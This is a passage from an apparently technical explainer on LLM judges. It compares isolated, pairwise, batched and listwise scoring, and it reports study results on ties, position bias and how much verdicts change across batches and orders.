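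The pairwise judge agreed with human preferences more often than the isolated judge did. The comparison used about 10,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. With single scores, the 70B isolated judge scored the preferred answer higher in only 50.6% of pairs. Averaging 32 scores raised this to 65.1%, compared with 67.0% for the pairwise vote. Most of the increase probably came from breaking ties, which would mean that many of these pairs had tied under single scores.

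### Using the probabilities behind a score

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, breaks ties without extra calls. Suppose a judge assigns a 40% probability to a score of 7, 35% to an 8 and 25% to a 9. The most likely score is 7, but the average is 7.85. If another answer's most likely score is also 7 but its average is 6.9, the two answers tie on their written scores, and the first ranks higher on the average.

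Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and three small open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which all the human votes agreed. Ties counted as half a point, and pairwise judges received each pair in both orders, so these results don't need re-scoring.

On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and Llama's was the same in 35%. Comparing average scores instead raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%. The two methods were almost equally accurate on the pairs that didn't tie, so nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties.

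A finer scale doesn't prevent ties if the program still uses only the most likely score. With 99 possible scores, GPT-4o tied on 20% of the pairs, slightly more than with nine. In one test, it gave multiples of five an average probability of 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for the numbers next to them. When Wang and colleagues used the average score instead, rounded to the nearest point on the scale, GPT-4o's ties fell to 3%.

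Written reasoning made the averages less useful. When the judges gave a short explanation before the score, nearly all the probability usually fell on one number. For GPT-4o's isolated scores, the standard deviation fell from 10% of the scale to 4%. Dropping the explanation improved accuracy on RewardBench across the four judges by 6.5 points when the averages were used, but by only 1.4 points when the most likely scores were used.

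The small models account for nearly all of that gain. Without the explanation, GPT-4o gained 0.6 points on RewardBench and lost 0.4 on MT-Bench. But small models needed the explanation when they had to name a winner directly. On MT-Bench, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without it, well below chance. The explanations were short, and the models, unlike the J1 judges, had no special training in reasoning about answers, so the result may not carry over to current reasoning models.

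The next table compares the two methods using averages throughout. Each figure is the method's best result, with or without an explanation. Pairwise judging has a slight advantage here because its best result can come from either naming a winner or scoring the two answers together.

| Judge | RewardBench, isolated | RewardBench, pairwise | MT-Bench, isolated | MT-Bench, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
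| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 82.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 80.4% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 80.9% |

GPT-4o did better on both RewardBench and MT-Bench when it saw the two answers together. The small models did better on RewardBench when they scored each answer separately, but on MT-Bench two of the three did better when they saw both answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of the second answer. The JudgeBench results for J1 support this, but too weakly to confirm it.

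Probabilities can also recover information from pairwise verdicts that flip. Wang and colleagues let Llama choose a win for either answer or a tie, then combined the results from the two orders in two ways. Taking the most likely verdict from each order and then combining them gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Adding the probabilities from both orders before picking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. The toy model predicts this loss when a program keeps only the winners' names. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points in the same comparison.

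### A comparison with GPT-5

The judges in these comparisons are old. GPT-4o and the Llama models behind J1 date from 2024, and Mistral-7B from 2023. The closest comparison with a newer judge is Landesberg's 2026 test of GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5 scored each answer alone from 0 to 100, and also viewed the two answers together and chose A, B or a tie.

The isolated scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while the pairwise judge declared a tie on only 3.9%. When ties earned half a point, isolated scoring agreed with the reference on 60.5% of pairs and pairwise judging on 80.6%. This 20-point gap is larger than the gaps of 2.5 and 3.7 points for GPT-4o in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

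GPT-5 could detect a difference between the answers in many of the tied pairs. On 3,662 pairs, the isolated scores tied although the reference preferred one answer. The pairwise judge almost always picked a winner on these pairs, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Landesberg attributes much of the problem to coarse scores, since GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available values.

The results for J1 and GPT-5 differ largely because their isolated scores tie at different rates. After training against known winners, the J1 judges gave tied scores on 8% to 17% of the pairs and were about as accurate as their pairwise counterparts. GPT-5 had no such training, and its scores tied on well over half of the pairs. Landesberg used one written score per answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much averaging would have narrowed the gap.

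GPT-5 may also have been unusually poor at scoring this data's answers one at a time. In a smaller test on 500 prompts, Landesberg had five other models score four answers per prompt in the same way. Choosing the answer GPT-5.2 scored highest captured 69.4% of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 21% for GPT-5 in the main test. Another weakness is that the reference labels are stored scores from an earlier evaluation system rather than human votes or checked solutions.

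Some of the extra winners in pairwise judging may also be spurious, as they were in the tests by Usami and colleagues. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that judge recorded speech, and one experiment varied only the loudness of a recording. One judge scored the versions identically in isolation but preferred the louder one in 59% of pairwise comparisons. If loudness is irrelevant to the criterion, that preference was an error.

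GPT-5's large advantage in pairs didn't carry over to choosing among four answers either. Landesberg also ran a stricter test that compared every answer with every other and accounted for the tokens each method used. In this test, full pairwise judging did worse than isolated scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

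## Experiments with many items in one prompt

Developers with thousands of comments or exam answers to grade often put dozens of them into one prompt, to send the instructions once per batch rather than once per item. A 2026 study of social-science annotation by Pipal and colleagues found that batches of 25 to 100 texts cut token costs by more than 80% and accuracy by less than 2 points with most current models. Xie and Alanwar, who cite that study, published experiments in October 2026 that tested whether an item gets the same verdict in a different batch.

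### The same items in new batches

The experiments used 2,000 items for each of three tasks. In the harm task, the models rated social-media comments on a five-level scale. Comments rated level 2 (insults or harassment aimed at a person) or higher counted as flagged. In the grading task, the models compared school students' short science answers with a reference answer and marked them incorrect, partial or correct. The decision was whether the answer was correct. In the third task, the models read reviews of local businesses and guessed how many stars the customer had given. The decision was whether the rating was four stars or more.

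Each model graded every item alone and in three random partitions of the 2,000 items into 80 batches of 25. The models always chose the most probable next token, so none of the differences came from random sampling. The table shows the share of decisions that changed between two random partitions. It also shows the larger of two baselines for trivial edits, one from renaming the item keys and the other from rewording the instruction.

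| Model | Harm, new batch | Harm, trivial edit | Grading, new batch | Grading, trivial edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 8.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% | 3.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% | 5.5% | 10.3% | 4.7% |
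| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 4.3% |

A new random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions for the five smaller models (4 to 9 billion parameters) and 6% to 15% for the four larger ones (14 to 32 billion). In every case, the new batch changed about two to three and a half times as many decisions as the trivial edit did.

Larger models generally changed fewer decisions, but Qwen3-32B changed almost as many harm decisions as Qwen3-8B. Smaller batches helped only modestly. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of the smaller models' decisions differed from the ones they made on isolated items, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty.

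### How accuracy hides the changes

Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with AUROC. On the harm task, AUROC is the probability that a random comment people rated as hate speech gets a higher level than a random comment they didn't, with ties counted as half. Moving from isolated to batched grading changed the smaller models' AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. A change of that size would pass most validation checks.

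This is partly because a judge can make the same number of errors on different items. Suppose it makes 20 errors on 100 items in each of two partitions. No decision flips if the errors fall on the same items, but 40 flip if they all fall on different items, and accuracy is 80% either way. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error rates in two partitions and *e*₁₂ is the share of items that the judge gets wrong in both, the flip rate is *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*e*₁₂. The models' error rates were between 20% and 38%, high enough that a large share of decisions could flip without changing accuracy.

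The other part of the explanation is that small shifts in a judge's scores flip many decisions. Suppose the judge compares a hidden score with a threshold, and the score is the sum of a part that belongs to the item and a part that comes from its batch. Let *D* be the batch's share of the score's total variance. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold lies at their median, two random batches lead to different decisions with probability

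arccos(1 − *D*)/π ≈ √(2*D*)/π.

A batch share of 1% therefore flips 4.5% of decisions, and a share of 10% flips 14.4%. The square root appears because an item can flip only when its score is close enough to the threshold for the batch to push it across, and the typical size of that push is a standard deviation, which is the square root of a variance.

AUROC falls roughly in proportion to *D* itself, so it changes much less. By Xie and Alanwar's formula, a batch share of 10% among items with the same label lowers an AUROC of 0.80 only to about 0.79. Their threshold model is a simplification, but it predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. For example, its predictions of the share of items that would get mixed decisions over six batches were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The actual share ranged from 24.5% to 49.9%.

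AUROC also doesn't measure how strict a judge is, because it depends only on the order of the grades. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of the comments when it graded them alone and 31% in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly. In an earlier run on a partly different sample, the same model flagged 58% of the comments that target a race when it graded them alone and 35% in batches. GLM-4-9B flagged more of these comments in batches, 55% compared with 49% alone. A platform that changed its batch size could therefore treat one group's complaints differently without the change showing up in its accuracy checks.

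On the harm task, the larger models even seemed to do better with batching, with AUROC higher by 0.011 to 0.057. Most of this gain came from ties in the grades given one at a time. When these models graded comments one at a time, they put 36% to 52% of them on level 3, and ties between hateful and harmless comments lower AUROC. When Xie and Alanwar used the probability-weighted average of the levels, which has no ties, the difference on harm was at most 0.012 in either direction.

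Star ratings were much steadier. A new batch changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of the decisions, 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points more than the trivial edits did. The task is easy for these models (they reached an AUROC of 0.96), so few reviews fall near the four-star cutoff. Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar set a threshold for the size of the effect. All five smaller models exceeded it on grading and none did on stars, so Xie and Alanwar claim a general effect only for ambiguous judgments.

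How steady the results are depends on the decision, though. The written star rating still changed for 16% to 21% of the reviews, mostly between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the line. All of these changes would affect a program that sorts reviews by exact rating.

On harm and grading, it would help only partly to batch the items the model is sure about and grade the others alone. Items the model was unsure about in isolation flipped 14% to 38% of the time between two partitions, but items it was sure about still flipped 6% to 21% of the time.

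### Order, slot and neighbours

Moving an item to a new batch changes the other items in the prompt, their order and the item's own slot. Xie and Alanwar separated these influences by changing some and keeping others fixed. When Qwen3-8B graded the harm comments, reordering the 25 comments in each batch changed 12.8% of decisions, and moving the comments to entirely new batches changed 14.9%. Only the second step replaces the neighbours, so their identity adds 2.1 points, or about 14% of the changed decisions. Giving each comment new neighbours but keeping its slot changed 13.0%, so the slot accounts for about an eighth of the changed decisions. Most of the rest comes from the order of the neighbours.

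Across the smaller models on harm and grading, order accounted for 42% to 69% of the variation between batches on the scale of the hidden scores, and the slot accounted for 9% to 32%. The identity of the neighbours accounted for 11% to 22%, according to the more precise of two estimates. The measure that Xie and Alanwar had fixed before the runs gave too much weight to the first slot, which is unusually stable, and with corrected weights the initial evidence for the neighbours' influence was borderline. In later runs, the models graded each batch in nine orders, and the neighbours' influence was above zero for every smaller model on both tasks.

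Distinguishing order effects from neighbour effects matters because a developer can average over orders more easily than over neighbours. Permutation voting grades the same batch in several orders and takes the majority verdict for each item, so each item keeps the same 24 neighbours. Xie and Alanwar applied it to two partitions and counted the verdicts that still differed between them.

| Orders per batch | Share of flips that remained |
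|---|---|
| 3 | 71% to 76% |
| 5 | 60% to 69% |
| 9 | 52% to 60% |

Nine orders cost nine times as much as one and still left more than half of the flips. This is partly because the neighbours were fixed, and partly because a majority vote ignores how far each score was from the threshold, so it removes noise slowly. In the threshold model, nine orders would still leave 42% to 45% of the flips even if the identity of the neighbours had no influence. With an unlimited number of orders, the remaining flips in the model would be 4.5% to 8.9% of all items.

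### Editing the texts and the earlier verdicts

Neighbours can affect how the model judges an item through their texts or through the verdicts the model has already written for them. In the swaps described earlier, texts and verdicts changed decisions at similar rates. Xie and Alanwar also made other edits at the same point, just before the model graded a chosen item, to test which features of the texts and verdicts matter. The ranges cover the five smaller models on harm and grading.

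| Edit | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Lower every earlier verdict by one level where possible | 8% to 54% |
| Shuffle the model's own earlier verdicts | 5% to 19% |
| Replace the earlier verdicts with those the same neighbours got alone | 2% to 12% |
| Replace the neighbours' texts with dashes | 12% to 41% |
| Let the model grade the chosen item first | 6% to 22% |

Lowering the verdicts usually had a much larger effect than shuffling them, so the model reacts to the severity of its earlier grades and not only to their presence. Using the verdicts that the neighbours received when judged alone changed the least. One explanation is that judging in a batch distorts the early grades, which then distort the later ones. The isolated verdicts may also fit the texts better than shuffled ones.

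Such mismatches limit what the edits can show. Suppose texts and verdicts each shifted the score by a separate amount. Then the two mixed pairings, each with the texts of one batch and the verdicts of the other, should not both score above both original batches, or both below them. In 8.7% of cases they clearly did, and their scores were nearly always closer to a probability of one half. The mixed prompts made the model less certain, so the swap rates partly reflect confusion that wouldn't arise in a normal batch.

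### Batched grades, isolated grades and human labels

Batches could agree with one another and still differ from isolated grading. On the harm and grading tasks, decisions from a single random batch differed from isolated decisions on 11% to 20% of items. Xie and Alanwar then had the smaller models grade every item in fifteen independent random batches and took the majority decision, which averages over both the neighbouring items and their order. The majority still differed from the isolated decision on 8.4% to 17.8% of items. Pooled over models and tasks, using fifteen batches reduced the disagreement only from 16.0% to 12.6%, so most of the disagreement is a systematic difference between the two formats.

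Part of that difference is a change in strictness. Gemma-4-E4B flagged fewer comments in batches than individually. When Xie and Alanwar adjusted its threshold so that both formats flagged the same number, the disagreement between formats on harm fell from 17.8% to 8.9%. Across all models and tasks, disagreement was 10.4% after the same adjustment. The remaining disagreement is about which items deserve the higher grade.

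A batch grade that disagrees with the isolated grade may still be correct. Each decision has only two options, so whenever the fifteen-batch majority and the isolated grade differed, exactly one of them matched the human label. The majority matched it more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task, and in one of those four it was right 83% of the time. In the other six, the isolated grade did at least as well. AUROC was also mixed for the smaller models. Batching lowered it from 0.717 to 0.686 for Granite on grading and raised it from 0.827 to 0.835 for Gemma on harm.

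Isolated grading isn't unusually reliable. After the adjustment for strictness, it differed from the majority of thirteen batches on 10.4% of items, compared with 11.0% when a single batch was checked against the majority of thirteen others. An isolated grade thus resembles one more draw from the range of grades that a model might give an ambiguous item. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on which other answers are in the prompt. This matters to a student who wants to know why an answer failed, but it doesn't make the grade more accurate.

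### Screening papers for systematic reviews

The search for a systematic review returns hundreds or thousands of papers, most of them irrelevant, so reviewers screen titles and abstracts to decide which to read. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini do this screening for 6,642 papers from five software-engineering reviews, both one at a time and in batches of 20. Batching changed between 5.6% and 26.7% of Llama's decisions, depending on the review, and between 1.3% and 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

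In one review, where only 71 of 2,048 papers were relevant, batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it corrected only 29 wrong decisions and made 85 correct ones wrong. Llama moved 101 papers from "exclude" to "include", and only 29 of them belonged there. The score still rose because F2 combines the share of relevant papers that the model includes with the share of included papers that are relevant, and gives more weight to the first. That weighting may be right for a review team, but the team would also have many more irrelevant papers to read.

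The direction of the changes depended on how many papers were relevant. In the four reviews where at most 17.4% of papers were relevant, batching raised the share that Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, batching lowered it by 25.3 points. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may drift towards including a middling share of each batch, but with only one balanced review, this remains a guess. Telling Llama the true share of relevant papers changed none of its 6,642 batched decisions.

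That exact match also suggests that random noise contributed little to Llama's changes. The result for GPT-5-mini is less certain, because adding the same sentence about the share of relevant papers changed 0.5% to 6.3% of its isolated decisions. Ordinary sensitivity to wording, or noise, may therefore explain part of its batch effect. Hida and colleagues used one arrangement of batches and one run per condition, so their data can't separate the effect of order from the effect of neighbouring items.

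### When a program acts on the scores

Batched scores often go to another program, which may keep everything above a cutoff or select the best response. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* measures how the order of the candidates affects these decisions. In its main test, the model scored 100 retrieved passages per query, 20 to a prompt, and a program kept those above a fixed cutoff. The overlap between two kept sets is the number of passages in both divided by the number in at least one, so two sets of ten that share eight passages have an overlap of 0.67.

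Five versions of Qwen3-4B, each trained differently, ranked the passages almost equally well, with NDCG@10 scores within 0.010 of one another. But when the passages were reordered, the overlap between the sets kept by a score cutoff ranged from 0.66 for the least stable version to 0.84 for the most stable. A small change in a passage's score can move it across the cutoff without changing the order of the top ten, which is all NDCG@10 depends on. The most stable version was trained with a penalty for giving the same passage different scores in two orders.

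*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* also tests a setup closer to ordinary LLM judging. The model scored four to eight chatbot responses to the same request, up to four per prompt, and a program took the best and the worst as a training example for another model. With unmodified Qwen3-4B, two random orders led to a different pair 88% of the time. This measure is strict because a change in either response counts. On four test sets that mark which responses are good, the order determined whether the top choice was right for 65% of the requests. The training penalty reduced this to 45%, so even a model trained for stability would often choose the wrong response as best because of the order.

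Scores given in a shared prompt depended on order in every task tested, but scoring responses together improved accuracy on some tasks. The trained model chose better on mathematics problems when it scored up to four responses together (0.807 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it scored each one alone (0.711). Scoring together also improved its choices on knowledge questions (0.675 compared with 0.602), but made them worse on RM-Bench, a set of adversarial comparisons (0.715 compared with 0.755). A separate model trained to score responses in isolation also did worse than the shared prompt on mathematics and knowledge, and better on RM-Bench. Scoring passages together or alone made no measurable difference to ranking quality.

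### Ranking a whole list

The same gap between quality and consistency appears in listwise ranking. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on film and book recommendations. Each model ranked lists of 15, 25 or 50 items in 20 random input orders. The rankings came from the probabilities of the item labels, so only the input order could change them.

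Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked lists of 25 films in different input orders, the average τ was 0.64, so two input orders led to opposite preferences on about 18% of the pairs.

Bito and colleagues also tested methods that try to correct position bias. The table shows results for two of them with the same model and films. The hit rate is the share of lists with at least one relevant film in the top five.

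| Method | Hit rate | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain listwise ranking | 55.6% | 0.64 | 82% |
| STELLA, adapted to lists | 59.2% | 0.12 | 56% |
| Repeated selection | 56.3% | 0.83 | 91% |

STELLA first uses practice lists to measure how an item's position affects the model's top choice. It then reshuffles the real list up to ten times and updates its estimate of which item is best. It had the highest hit rate with all three models on both films and books, and it gave items from each input position a more even chance of reaching the top five. However, its rankings were the least consistent between runs in every test. For Llama on films, two runs agreed on only 56% of the pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

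A method can treat positions evenly on average over many lists and still give almost unrelated rankings of the same list. The most consistent method was repeated selection, which picks the best item, removes it and reshuffles the rest, but it needs 25 calls in sequence to rank a list of 25.

### What about frontier judges?

Most of these results come from small open models that graded without reasoning first, so they can't show how often a frontier judge would change its verdicts, especially one that reasons through each item before grading. The trend with size is also too unclear to extrapolate. The large versions of Gemma and GLM were steadier than the small ones, while the Qwen models improved with size on grading but not on harm.

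Xie and Alanwar also report an earlier test of a closed model, Jev 1.13, on COLD and ToxiCN, two test sets for detecting offensive or toxic Chinese text. Putting 16 texts in a batch changed 9.2% of the model's decisions on COLD and 10.7% on ToxiCN, while rerunning the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%. The model returns a probability for each item instead of writing the verdicts one after another, so the test covers only the influence of the other texts in the batch.

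The strongest judge in these experiments is a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, which *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* includes for comparison. It ranked passages better than all five trained versions of Qwen3-4B, but the sets it kept under different orders overlapped by only 0.71, less than those of the most stable trained version. When it scored chatbot responses, two random orders led to a different best-and-worst pair 49% of the time, compared with 88% for untrained Qwen3-4B. About half of the training examples would therefore still depend on the order.

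Tied scores and random variation in the judge make these figures hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 gave the same score to nearly half of all pairs of candidates, so the results depend heavily on how the program breaks ties. The 49% figure comes from a rule that ignores input order. With a stable sort, which keeps ties in input order, the share of changed pairs rose to 85%, an increase that a developer can avoid by changing only the tie-breaking rule. GPT-5.4's scores also vary between runs of the same prompt. In a small check on three search queries, it repeated 96.3% of its grades, but nobody measured how much this noise adds to the changed pairs.

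A developer can run the basic test on any newer judge without human labels. The developer grades the same items under two random partitions, repeats the first partition with renamed keys, and counts the decisions that differ. Xie and Alanwar recommend that anyone who batches items report this count and the disagreement between batched and isolated grading.

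## Keeping one prompt and averaging over orders

Developers can keep all the answers in one prompt and still reduce position bias by running the prompt with the answers in several orders and combining the results. This works with any judge and needs no training, unlike J1's consistency reward. If a deterministic judge scores the answers in every possible order and a program averages each answer's scores, their original order can't change the result, because every starting order leads to the same set of prompts. Isolated scoring offers the same guarantee, but with a shared prompt each score can still depend on the other answers.

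Two answers have only two orders, so averaging over both takes two calls. With ten answers there are 3,628,800 orders, so a program can only sample a few, and two runs that sample different orders may rank the answers differently.

### Declaring a tie or averaging the scores

Zheng and colleagues' cautious rule counts a pair as a tie unless the same answer wins in both orders. They also described judging each pair only once, in a random order, which halves the number of judge calls and relies on position errors cancelling out over many pairs. This can work for a benchmark's average win rate, but not for best-of-N selection.

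The cautious rule can leave many pairs undecided. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and counted how often the second judgment failed to mirror the first. This happened in 25.3% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama3-8B. With Llama as the judge, the rule would produce a winner for less than a quarter of the pairs.

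Whether those ties help depends on the test set. Soumik (2026), a separate paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, applied the rule to five judges. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 points, but the gain was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper counted a tie as correct if the human label was also a tie. Under this scoring, the rule cannot raise a judge's score on a test set where every pair has a known winner, because it keeps the first verdict when the second agrees and otherwise replaces it with a tie, which is always wrong.

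Soumik also found almost no position bias in these judges, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the test used pairs of identical answers. Gondara and colleagues showed that a judge can call identical answers a tie and still favour one position when the answers differ. Swapping the order also leaves other biases in place. Averaged over both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for Markdown formatting over plain prose with the same content was still +0.76 on the same scale.

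Averaging the margins from the two orders preserves more information than recording a tie, but the scale needs enough room at the ends. Gondara and colleagues warn about this for their five-step scale from −2 to +2. Suppose a judge prefers an answer by 2 points and adds 1 point for whichever answer comes first. When the preferred answer comes first, its margin should be +3, but the scale stops at +2. When it comes second, its margin is +1. The average is 1.5 instead of 2, so the preferred answer still wins, but by less than it should.

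Averaging also makes it tempting to name a winner when the judge is unsure. Wang and colleagues added Llama's probabilities from both orders before picking a verdict. This made Llama more accurate on RewardBench but raised its mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. The error is 0.25 for a tie, 0 for a correct winner and 1 for a wrong one, so turning a tie into a winner lowers the expected error only if the winner is right more than 75% of the time. When Wang and colleagues kept the averaged preference as a number instead of converting it into a verdict, accuracy was almost the same and the error was 0.222. There is therefore no reason to round the preference for a program that can use the number directly, for example to weight training examples.

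The program also has to read the probabilities at the right point in the reply. Reading them from the first token takes little compute, but a judge may not start its reply with a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge started with something else. When the answers swapped places, the verdicts read from the first token flipped on 89.7% of these pairs, while the verdicts in the finished replies flipped on 47.5%. Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so an accuracy check would usually miss the problem.

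### Scoring 90 passages fifteen times

The most direct comparison between repeated isolated scoring and repeated joint judging comes from document search. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro a query and the top 30 or 90 passages from a search system. The models scored each passage from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (contains the exact answer), either alone or in a batch. They scored each passage once or 15 times, with random sampling on, and a program ranked the passages by mean score. The models also ranked whole lists directly, and a program merged 15 of these rankings into the ranking that disagreed with them least.

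The tests covered two public search collections and a private one with 100 legal queries. The measure of ranking quality is NDCG@10. It divides the relevance of each of the top ten passages by log₂(rank + 1), so that lower places count for less, then adds up the results and divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order. If only one passage is relevant, the score is 100% when that passage comes first, 50% when it comes third and zero when it falls below tenth place.

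The table shows GPT-4o's results for the legal queries with 90 passages each. The search system's own order scored 37.2%.

| Method | NDCG@10, one round | NDCG@10, 15 rounds | Calls per query for 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated scoring | 44.9% | 46.8% | 1,350 |
| Batches of 30, search order | 43.6% | 47.1% | 45 |
| Batches of 30, same neighbours, new order each round | 40.4% | 50.6% | 45 |
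| Batches of 30, new neighbours and new order each round | 43.8% | 51.3% | 45 |
| One batch of 90, search order | 43.5% | 48.5% | 15 |
| One batch of 90, new order each round | 29.0% | 45.1% | 15 |
| Listwise ranking, search order | 46.0% | 48.4% | 15 |
| Listwise ranking, new order each round | 9.4% | 13.2% | 15 |

After one round, isolated scoring was slightly ahead of every kind of batch. After 15 rounds, it had gained 1.9 points, while fully reshuffled batches of 30 had gained 7.5 and finished 4.5 points ahead. All 15 rounds of these batches took half as many calls as a single round of isolated scoring, although the model had to read every passage 15 times.

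With 15 rounds, fully reshuffled batches of 10 or 30 beat isolated scoring in 17 of the 18 combinations of model, collection and list length. The exception was Claude 3 Sonnet on 90 legal passages, where isolated scoring won by 43.5% to 41.3%. With one round, the batches beat isolated scoring in only eight combinations. Some of the winning margins are only about a point, and the tables don't include confidence intervals, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single difference.

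Batches of 90 were too large for these models. Korikov and colleagues plotted the average scores of relevant and irrelevant passages by position in the prompt. In batches of 30, relevant passages scored higher at every position. In batches of 90, the difference almost disappeared towards the end, and GPT-4o also did worse in the middle. Reshuffling puts every passage near the front in some rounds, but with only 15 rounds, most of a passage's scores still come from positions where the model is poor at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

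The first passages in a batch tended to get higher scores, so cutting the list into batches without shuffling could boost passages 31 and 61 of the original list just because a new batch started there.

Listwise ranking failed when the input was shuffled. The models often returned the same sequence of positions for different shuffles, such as the third passage, then the twelfth, then the thirteenth, regardless of what those passages contained. The resulting rankings were nearly random, and merging 15 of them didn't help much.

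Listwise ranking doesn't always fail this way. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank six chatbot answers per MT-Bench prompt, in shuffled order and without written reasoning. Its rankings agreed with human votes on 86.8% of pairs, compared with 83.2% when it scored each answer separately, using averaged scores. The length of the list may explain the difference, but nobody has tested the two setups side by side.

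### Why repetition helps batches more

Korikov and colleagues conjecture that a larger prompt makes scores vary more across rounds, so averaging helps more. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it makes sense statistically. Suppose that part of a score's error is the same in every round, with variance *P*, and the rest changes from round to round, with variance *V*. After *m* rounds, the error variance of the average is *P* + *V*/*m*. Repeating an isolated prompt changes only the random sampling, so *V* is probably small and averaging removes little error. Reshuffling a batch makes position errors change between rounds, so they become part of *V* and shrink as *m* grows.

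The table supports this account. Repeating identical batches of 30 gained 3.5 points, not much more than repeating isolated calls did. Changing the order within the same batches brought the final score to 50.6%, and changing the neighbours as well added only another 0.7 points. So for GPT-4o on this collection, most of the benefit came from varying the order.

Variation alone can't explain why the batches finished ahead. With enough rounds, *V*/*m* becomes negligible and only the lasting error, *P*, matters, so *P* must also have been smaller for the batches. One possible reason is that seeing other passages helps the model apply the scale consistently. Another is that varied scores break more ties. If an isolated judge gives two passages a 2 in all 15 rounds, they remain tied, while reshuffled batches might give them averages of 1.8 and 2.1.

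Varying the prompt can also improve isolated scoring. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared ten runs of the same rubric prompt with ten runs that moved each score option through every position in the rubric. Scores from the varied prompts agreed better with human ratings in 8 of the 12 combinations tested and were never detectably worse. The gains came from judges with a strong preference for certain positions. Korikov and colleagues repeated their isolated prompt unchanged, so their experiment may understate the benefit of repeated isolated scoring.

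They also measured the quality of the final rankings but not their stability. The threshold model for batches gives a rough estimate of it. If every round has new neighbours and a new order, averaging *m* scores divides the batch's share of the variance by about *m*. The flip rate depends on the square root of that share, so it falls by a factor of about √*m*. A judge whose single-round decisions flip 14.4% of the time would still flip about 5% of the time after nine rounds and 4% after 15. When Xie and Alanwar kept the batches fixed and took majority votes, more than half of the flips remained after nine orders.

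### When the order carries information

Chatbot answers are usually listed in an arbitrary order, so any effect of that order on the verdict is an error. Search results are different because the search system has already put the passages it rates most relevant near the top. In the experiment by Korikov and colleagues, that order scored 37.2% on its own, compared with 9.4% for listwise ranking of a shuffled list.

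A model that gives more weight to the top of such a list may therefore rank better than one that ignores position. With the single batch of 90, one round scored 43.5% in search order and 29.0% after shuffling, which shows how large this benefit can be. In search order, the relevant passages tend to be near the front, where the model can still distinguish them from the others.

Isolated scoring also used the search order. A four-value scale produces many ties among 90 passages, and the program put tied passages in search order. The 44.9% for isolated scoring therefore reflects both the model's scores and the search ranking. Breaking ties this way is sensible because the developer chooses when the search order applies. A model's position bias might favour the same passages, but it would favour the top of the list just as much if the search results were bad.

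### When one verdict affects the next

Averaging over shuffled orders treats the effect of the surrounding prompt as noise. Li and Ding (2026) instead modelled that effect in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each read the same 30 research proposals in one prompt and accepted or rejected them in turn. Each judge did this for 200 random orders, giving 6,000 verdicts.

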